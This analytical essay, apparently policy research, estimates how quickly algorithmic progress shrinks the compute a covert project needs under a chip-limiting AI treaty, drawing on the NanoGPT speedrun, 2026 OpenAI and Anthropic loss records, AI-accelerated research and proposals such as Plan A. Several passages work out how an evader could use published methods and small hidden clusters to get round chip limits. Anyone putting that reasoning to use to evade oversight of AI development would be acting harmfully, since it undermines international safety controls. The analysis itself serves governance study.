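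They also trained two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Together, layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster way of running the same calculations on a chip cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Two compute-dependent advances made the smaller model worse. Sparse attention, in which the model looks at only part of the preceding text, almost doubled the compute the smaller model needed. In the larger model, it increased the compute needed only slightly.

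The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither compute-dependent advance overtook the baseline. The benefit of the supposedly compute-independent advances fell by about half between the two sizes, so they may also depend on compute.

Gundlach's team and Forethought also disagree about how much compute mixture-of-experts models save. Gundlach's team assumed a constant factor of about 2. Forethought cites two other studies, which found a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the saving was still growing at those scales. If these results are right, scale-dependent improvements account for even more of past progress than Gundlach's team calculated.

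DeepSeek-V3 is the main real-world example in the paper by Sanderson and colleagues. Its final training run used 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a restricted version of the H100 made for China. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs no better. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls cannot stop a capable developer from reaching the frontier, though they acknowledge that the two models differ in many ways and that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

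*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. This is compatible with DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek used about an eleventh of Meta's chip-hours, but its run would still have kept 1,300 chips busy for 90 days, and 16 chips would have needed 20 years to complete it.

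### What eight chips can discover

Small experiments do lead to real improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

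That is a factor of about 6.5 a year, faster than most estimates for the frontier. However, the contest started from a 2019 design, so many of the early records came from catching up with published research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques contestants imported directly, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. A covert project that already uses the best published methods has little left to import. Adaptation and invention together amount to a factor of about 2.4 a year, and invention alone to 1.3.

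Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the speedrun contest's gains over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6x a year. The ablation study's 155x gain at 10^18 FLOP, spread over 2012 to 2023, gives almost the same rate. Gundlach admits that the match is suspiciously close. For 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the ablation experiments predict a total gain of 2.85x, but the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on that benchmark or at that model size, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

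The contest keeps the training data fixed, so it leaves out the important savings that come from better data. Another project, nanochat, matches GPT-2 for $73, whereas GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware better and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 per year.

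Several lines of evidence therefore put the efficiency gain for very small models at a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 a year. This is slower than at the frontier, but it still halves the compute needed every nine to twenty months.

Some small-scale discoveries also carry over to large models. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, an optimiser that Chinese companies later used in the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contestants needed only eight H100s to demonstrate it, half the number that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Other tricks will probably not transfer, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said of some. A covert project would have to try them in larger runs to find out which ones do.

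### A new paradigm

All of this evidence comes from language models that learn from huge amounts of text. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace them, one that does not get its abilities from training data and needs very little compute to reach human-level intelligence. If such a system is possible, the significant quantity could drop in a single step to a handful of chips, and nobody could have predicted the drop from estimates of g.

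Byrnes estimates that researchers have improved the core learning algorithm of language models less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it. Byrnes takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best that an approach allows, and that they would do the same with a new one. In that case, a new paradigm could go from its first working version to an efficient one very quickly. Byrnes does not consider the analogy with language models strong evidence, and it gives little indication of whether anyone will find such a paradigm or how much compute it would need.

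Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, doubts that large savings at fixed compute are easy to find, and asks why nobody has found them already if they are. His doubt applies here too. Decades of failure to build an efficient brain-like system are a reason to think one is unlikely to appear in any one year, but a weaker reason to ignore the possibility in an agreement that may have to last for decades. Gradually tightening the tolerance would not help, because the significant quantity would drop suddenly, probably below anything a chip count could detect.

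### What this does to the significant quantity

If savings depend on the size of the run, the basic model needs a rate that does too:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) / g(C)

In this version, C is the FLOP that the dangerous training run requires in year t. As better methods shrink the run, each further improvement saves less, so C falls more slowly. A single g measured at the frontier would then overstate how far C falls.

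The size of the error depends on how far the run shrinks. Suppose that g is 3 for a run of 10^24 FLOP and declines steadily to 1.6 at 10^18, losing the same proportion with each tenfold reduction in size. A requirement of 320 H100e for a 90-day run then falls as follows:

| Years | Constant g of 3 | g that declines with size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 36 | 37 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

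The correction makes almost no difference because the dangerous run still takes nearly 10^22 FLOP after five years, and the assumed rate at that scale is about 2.4. The rate of 1.6 applies to runs of about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can finish in 42 minutes.

A hidden cluster with few chips can still perform a lot of computation if it runs for long enough. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same amount that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives for the compute frontier in 2025. An evader who ran a cluster that size for a year would therefore get nearly the full benefit of transformers and a large part of the benefit of the Chinchilla correction.

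Scale dependence is more reassuring about how quickly the compute requirement would fall. Only new methods reduce the compute needed for a capability that today's methods can already reach, and part of the progress in the historical record came instead from applying known methods to ever larger runs. The experiments' estimate for 2019 to 2023, which leaves out the switch to transformers, is equivalent to a factor of 1.3 a year. At that rate, a requirement of 320 H100e would take more than eleven years to fall to 16, compared with two years and nine months at g = 3. Forethought similarly concludes that if most past improvements were scale-dependent, a fixed cap on training runs would remain effective for longer than its designers assumed.

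But a factor of 1.3 is hard to reconcile with the progress of recent models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Qwen models and finds that the compute needed to match the older one fell elevenfold in seven and a half months. Growth in compute cannot explain this, because the newer model used less compute. Anson Ho also notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. The ablation study did not test data or post-training, so its low rate reflects only some of the improvements a covert project could use.

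The evidence is mixed on whether those other improvements reach small runs. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is plentiful, so smaller developers gain more. Reinforcement learning seems to help larger models more. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward success, and small models reach a much lower ceiling. A covert project could get around this by starting from a capable model that someone else has trained.

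### Using a method without discovering it

Josephson argues that developers with a lot of compute have an advantage in research because the most valuable advances may look useless, or even harmful, in small experiments. The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can run experiments near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal which ideas will work at scale.

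This reply is not reassuring for a treaty, because a hidden cluster could plausibly have dozens of H100s too. The ablation study needed much less. Gundlach's team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a much older Nvidia chip, and could see that transformers scale better than LSTMs. A covert team could compare slopes in the same way. It would still make mistakes, because many ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones, and it would have little compute to spare for checking.

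A team that copies its methods avoids most of this work. Byrnes suggests that the Chinchilla correction, for example, took until 2022 partly because finding the error required many massive training runs, which only a few companies could afford. Anyone can now read the result in a published paper and apply it with a short calculation. With it, a covert project planning a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about an eighteenth of the compute that the older rule would require.

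## What happens to the rate if algorithmic research continues?

Every estimate of g so far rests on models released before 2026. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal records suggesting that progress sped up that year. If better methods caused the speed-up, an agreement that limits chips but not research has to allow for the significant quantity shrinking faster than the older data imply.

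### The break in OpenAI's record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the loss log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 is about the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely next tokens.

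Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how one fits the trend. METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

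The second line covers less than a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. The improvement started with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits its sample of code is small, and it changed the way it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the curve may hide some early progress and make the break look sharper than it was. But the tokens changed in 2024, so that can't have produced the drop in 2026.

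Anthropic's record also makes an artefact less likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows that Anthropic's loss also falls over time. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the companies use different test data and Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

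### From loss to efficiency

Neither curve measures g. A developer can lower the loss by improving its methods or by using more compute, and the compute of the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. To separate the two effects, one can write

g = 10^(r/s) / c

Here r is the yearly fall in loss, s is the fall that ten times more compute would produce with unchanged methods, and c is the factor by which training compute grew each year. The term 10^(r/s) is the yearly growth factor of *effective compute*, which combines more compute and better methods. An outsider can get r from OpenAI's record, but would also need s for that particular sample of code and the training compute of each model.

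The answer varies enormously with those missing numbers. The values of s and c below are only illustrative:

| Fall in loss from 10 times more compute (s) | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth after | g after, if compute grew 5-fold a year | g after, if compute grew 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 times a year | 1,300 times a year | 260 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 36 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
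| 0.15 | 1.4 | 11 | 2.2 | below 1 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's effective compute grew by a factor of less than 3 a year before 2026. By most estimates, better methods alone multiply effective compute by 3 or more a year. So OpenAI's pretraining runs probably grew very little and may have shrunk, which would happen if the company used better methods to make its models cheaper. The loss curve can therefore be flat despite large efficiency gains, or steep despite modest ones if the company suddenly trains on many more chips.

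The calculation is simpler for two models with the same loss, because s drops out. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model from early 2025, so the ratio of its training compute to that of GPT-5.5 would give OpenAI's efficiency gain over about a year. But outsiders have only uncertain compute estimates for models since 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the training compute of these models as the new data needed to estimate g. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, also worked on METR's analysis of the loss data.

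The break still needs an explanation. Scaling laws flatten as the loss approaches its floor, so s shrinks over time and steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss more and more slowly, but at OpenAI the loss started falling faster.

### What changed in 2026

A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and then used a stock of chips that had grown in the meantime. Five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a very large training run, since outsiders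 usually estimate that one takes three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis that others have to improve on, but does not claim that it is definitely true.

If gw is right, the steep line combines two things that affect g differently. One is the saved-up research, which is a real gain in efficiency but should be counted over the two years in which people did the work. The other is the jump in training compute, which is not a gain in efficiency. Since late 2022, loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year. With s at 0.10, that means effective compute grew threefold each year, which is unremarkable. Anthropic's smoother curve also fits this account, since a company whose loss had kept falling had less to catch up on.

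Others credit AI with much of the research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal information, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up, and that METR guesses AI was the main cause.

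METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, brings that below 50% by counting the extra chips that Anthropic would have wanted for its researchers' experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double progress through labour alone. Doubling both labour and research compute would have the same effect. The difference matters for a treaty because a limit on chips would also limit the compute available for experiments.

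Anthropic's acceleration may also have a less dramatic cause, which is that the company was later than OpenAI to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, responds to METR's assessment by comparing the companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put benchmark results on one scale. Each company sped up once. OpenAI's yearly gain roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Coding agents were not yet good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though an index built from one set of machine-learning tasks showed none. Those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions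 that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can explain a change in Anthropic's capability scores but not a change in either company's pretraining loss. For OpenAI's loss, gw's explanation seems the most likely because it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the drop. AI assistance fits all the data and probably contributed in 2026, but the published curves can't show how much.

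### Why capability scores did not break

METR reports no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index, though a sudden sevenfold gain in pretraining productivity might be expected to produce a similar jump in what models can do. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance by working through a problem at length. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both this skill and the quality of the base model. On this explanation, OpenAI's progress relied on the two in different proportions at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis,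 and its notes get less review than its reports.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss.

The capability indices are the better guide for a treaty because the parties care about what a covert project could do with its model. Based on these indices, it is hard to justify multiplying earlier estimates of g by anything close to seven. But like other benchmark results, the indices also reflect the compute used to produce longer answers.

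### When better AI makes AI cheaper

Whatever caused the break, AI could raise g in the years ahead. Better methods yield more capable models, these do more of the research, and the research yields still better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. The condition is

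return to research × AI's effect on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper puts both at threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is derived from the relation between training compute and the ECI. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, so efficiency has to improve by about 15% to add one point. The feedback loop between capability and research therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

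When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, coding tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, but also expects the gain per point to be rising. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that individual researchers at Anthropic were plausibly more than twice as productive, because they were merging eight times as much code. With a twofold gain, the loop would have 0.28 of the strength it needs.

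This result depends on g, which is disputed. If g was already 10, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research effort grew only threefold a year, the return to research was 2.1 rather than 1. The loop's strength is then about 1.2 with the fourfold figure and 0.6 with the twofold one. The published estimates of g and of AI's usefulness therefore allow a strength above or below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and notes that existing evaluations do not identify how much an improvement in AI speeds up later AI development.

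The condition matters most under an agreement that freezes the number of chips. Suppose that g starts at 3, that staff and chips stay constant, and that doubling research effort doubles the yearly gain in efficiency. The significant quantity then falls as follows:

| Strength of the loop | Years until the significant quantity falls tenfold | g at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does not help) | 8.2 | 1.1 |
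| 0.56 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

Below a strength of 1, progress slows as the remaining improvements get harder to find. In the past, developers offset this by adding researchers and chips every year. An agreement that stopped the growth in chips would remove part of that offset, even if it did not restrict research.

Davidson finds that METR's assessment of Anthropic strengthens the case for a self-accelerating loop, because Anthropic got much more research labour from a given rise in capability than Davidson had expected. The evidence on whether a shortage of chips would limit the loop is weaker. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but it does not test the more moderate view that a chip shortage would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.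 METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months but was not confident about this. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not turn out to be self-accelerating.

AI will also help with some parts of the work more than others, which could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the compute. If AI eliminates nearly all the compute that one of them needs, the total falls by only about half. Similarly, if software already runs a chip at half its peak speed, better software can at most double the chip's output.

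Better data may offer more room for efficiency gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better methods by 3.7. The combined factor is 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, in line with other estimates for small models. Greenblatt notes that many of the data improvements look like something an automated researcher could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. If so, AI can speed up the kind of research that has saved the most compute at this scale. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and they did not test whether AI-generated text can replace new human writing once developers have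 used most of what exists.

### A range for planning

Doubling the speed of research squares g. If a year's progress takes six months, the compute needed falls threefold twice in a year, so a g of 3 becomes 9. The speed-up at Anthropic was about twofold. Under a treaty that held research compute constant, Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling the speed would take 3.5 times as much research labour. If AI only doubled labour, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, and g would rise from 3 to about 5.

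Attributing all of Anthropic's acceleration to methods gives a much higher estimate of g. Suppose capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and g was 3 before the speed-up, so that effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year. Doubling the yearly gain in capability would then require effective compute to grow by 13.5², or about 180-fold, a year. Dividing by the 4.5-fold growth in training compute gives a g of about 40. This is probably too high, because it counts reinforcement learning and longer answers as pure savings, even though both use compute.

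If research continues without restriction, a reasonable range for g is therefore 3 to 40, with 10 as a working value. A requirement of 320 H100e would fall to 16 in 10 months if g is 40, and in 33 months if g is 3. The bottom of the range applies if progress in 2026 was mostly catching up. The upper part applies to a project that copies a capability someone has already demonstrated, since catch-up rates were 10 to 20 even before 2026.

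OpenAI and Anthropic have measured their losses, and outsiders can see the companies' benchmark scores. The rest of the range relies on assumptions. Nobody has published the training compute needed to turn the 2026 losses into a value of g, and the productivity figures are largely self-reported by staff. The range also assumes that the pace of 2026 lasts, so it is more reliable for the first two years of an agreement than for the first ten. Progress could slow, as in the table above, or jump. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

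A covert project may not learn of each improvement when a leading company finds it. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy of this kind delays a covert project by a fixed amount of time. If the project is always a year behind the best methods, it needs g times as many chips as it would with those methods, but the number it needs still falls by a factor of g every year.

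## What happens to the rate if algorithmic research is slowed?

Better algorithms come from research labour and research compute. Research labour is the people and AI systems that think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and research compute is the chips on which they run experiments. An agreement can restrict either input, and the effect on g depends on how easily researchers can substitute one for the other.

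Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a large enough supply of clever researchers can get by with few chips. When it is below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the work. The standard formula is

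R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress has this form, with γ = 0.45, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumes σ = 1 in its main model.

The table assumes γ is 0.45 and shows how fast research would go, as a multiple of its present speed, if an agreement cut research compute to a fifth. The last two columns also assume a tenfold increase in labour, which AI systems working as researchers could supply.

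| σ | Compute cut to a fifth | Compute cut to a fifth, ten times the labour | Compute unchanged, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| Near 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

If σ is well above 1, the cap slows research by less than half, and AI labour soon more than offsets the loss. If σ is 0.5 or lower, research stays slow no matter how much AI labour is added.

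### Estimates from four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The size of that increase gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like close substitutes.

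The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

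Both results mostly hold with different data. With only DeepMind's data, which has the best wage figures, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, they are 1.49 and −0.77. But calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, although it is just below 1 rather than above it.

The weakest input is research compute, which companies rarely disclose. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, so the data cannot show how companies respond when it does. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

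So the study leaves the value of σ uncertain, though it identifies what the value depends on. Many tricks that work in small runs fail in large ones, which is a reason to expect σ to be below 1. But researchers can extrapolate from small runs to some extent, and Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 is evidence against a σ close to zero. A value between 0.5 and 1 seems the most plausible, but this is a judgement, and the published estimates rule out few values.

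### What a cap has to cover

The version of the model with frontier experiments measures research compute relative to the largest training run. If a treaty cuts both to a fifth, researchers can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and the model predicts no slowdown. Limiting only the size of training runs could speed up research, because each relevant experiment would need less compute. The methods researchers found this way would suit runs of the permitted size, and a covert project would probably be training at about that size too.

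A limit on training runs may also fail to restrict the leading companies at all. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have restricted these models or the research behind them.

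In Whitfill and Wu's model, research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the available chips can run. A cap that counts those chips therefore restricts both labour and compute. Labour can still grow a little under the cap, because more efficient algorithms let more copies run on the same chips. But if σ is below 1, the extra copies cannot keep accelerating research under a fixed cap unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

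The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, has drafted rules of this kind in *How to pace the US frontier*. The rules would make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The remaining 5% would have to cover all research on capabilities, including the AI systems that help with it. The group assumes that the safety research would produce as much capability progress as another 5% spent on capabilities research. If companies would otherwise spend half of their compute on research and development, the rules would cut the effective amount to a fifth of that, as in the table.

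Auditors with the same access as employees would check how companies used their chips. The proposal also bans companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, which closes one loophole where a company could have a customer generate training data and send it back.

Another of the group's options would restrict AI labour directly by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while AI progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, but a large effect once progress is fast. Fixed shares of compute, by contrast, gain most of their time at lower levels of capability. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on a further constraint that would apply even without a treaty. Some research steps have to wait for the results of others,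 so millions of virtual researchers may achieve less than their number suggests.

### Plan A: more chips, slower algorithms

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. After a temporary shutdown, companies continue building data centres and training better models, but regulators limit algorithmic progress, so most of the improvement comes from using more chips.

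Slowing algorithmic research matters because a covert project can copy leaked methods but would still have to obtain its own chips. If lawful developers improve their models by using ten times as many chips, the significant quantity doesn't change. If they get the same improvement from better algorithms and the methods leak, the significant quantity falls to a tenth of what it was.

Under Plan A's rule of *total research transparency*, companies have to publish all their AI research, but not their models' weights. This gives a company less reason to fund research, because its competitors would get every discovery. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit, along with easier verification and a wider debate about safety. However, the rule also seems to help a covert project, which could read everything the companies publish.

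Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much publication discourages research. Suppose that g is 10 and that secrecy keeps a covert project one year behind the best methods. Publication removes the delay, which immediately cuts the number of chips the project needs to a tenth. If publication also lowers g from 10 to 3, that number then falls more slowly, and after about two years the project needs more chips than it would have needed under secrecy. If g falls only to 8, this takes about ten years.

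Critics of the plan doubt that the discouragement would be strong. A company that discovers something still gets to use it first, and the chance to publish may attract good researchers. The AI Futures Project now accepts that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. One critic thinks regulators could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and imagines a small American agency that hears early about a suspicious training method from India but is still talking to the Indian regulator when European and American companies copy it. Even the plan's designers expect some progress to continue, since AI safety research produces it as a side effect.

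The growing stock of chips also makes it harder to slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress. It studies the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so under its model the two growth rates must be proportional. More chips would therefore normally bring faster algorithmic progress. Plan A has to break that link by keeping most of the new chips away from research, which requires something like the compute shares described above.

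A large stock of chips is also dangerous if the agreement collapses, because its owners could immediately switch the chips to training and research. AI Futures Project staff call such chips "dry tinder". Plan A therefore includes *mutually assured compute destruction*, which lets each side destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapses.

### The alternative: fewer chips

A participant in the online discussion of Plan A proposed the reverse, with governments heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithmic research continue. The participant expected the shortage of compute to slow that research substantially, and thinks that in many cases this policy alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

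That claim implies a range for g. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in four years, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and g between 3 and 10, developers would need to increase effective compute between 33,000-fold and 4 million-fold. If the number of chips stopped growing and better methods had to supply the whole increase over 19 to 34 years, g would average between 1.4 and 2.2.

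The result by Whitfill and colleagues supports the idea that a chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress. If growth in compute fell from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a g of 3 would fall to 1.3 and a g of 10 would fall to 1.9. However, they describe their experimental support as limited, and they assume that AI research does not become a self-sustaining loop. The forecast could therefore fail if such a loop began, which is the situation an agreement most needs to prevent.

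Enforcement looks easier than under Plan A, because chips and chip factories are physical objects and a regulator does not have to judge which ideas are dangerous. But a smaller lawful stock makes a hidden cluster relatively more powerful. Plan A discusses a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, which would be 1/400 of a world stock of 200 million. If the stock stayed at 20 million, the same cluster would be 1/40 of it.

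If the significant quantity is defined in absolute terms, the comparison depends on the g that each design achieves. At g = 1.5 the significant quantity falls about 58-fold in ten years, and at g = 2 it falls about 1,000-fold. Plan A is the better design if its regulators can hold g to 1.5 while the number of chips grows. If they can't, they will have to keep track of more and more chips while algorithms improve quickly.

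That second burden can cancel the benefit of a lower g. If a constant share of chips goes missing, the inventory error grows in line with the stock. If g is 1.5 and the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, the ratio of the significant quantity to the inventory error falls by a factor of 2.25 each year, as it would with a fixed stock and a g of 2.25. The actual effect should be smaller, because inspectors could track chips made under the agreement from the factory onwards.

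### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed slowing development by a different measure. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim's post in response quotes an example of a milestone that would meet this condition, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data.

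Anthropic objects that a limit on loss leaves developers free to improve everything else. Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

Better training methods are the more serious problem for an agreement that counts chips. Holding the loss fixed is much like holding capability fixed, so the compute needed to reach the limit falls by a factor of g each year. If developers stay at the limit for two years with g at 10, they can then reach it with a hundredth of the compute, as can any covert project that obtains their methods. When the limit rises, a lawful developer with the same chips can immediately train with 100 times the effective compute. Developers who cannot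 use their chips to pretrain a more capable model may also use more of them for experiments, which would raise g.

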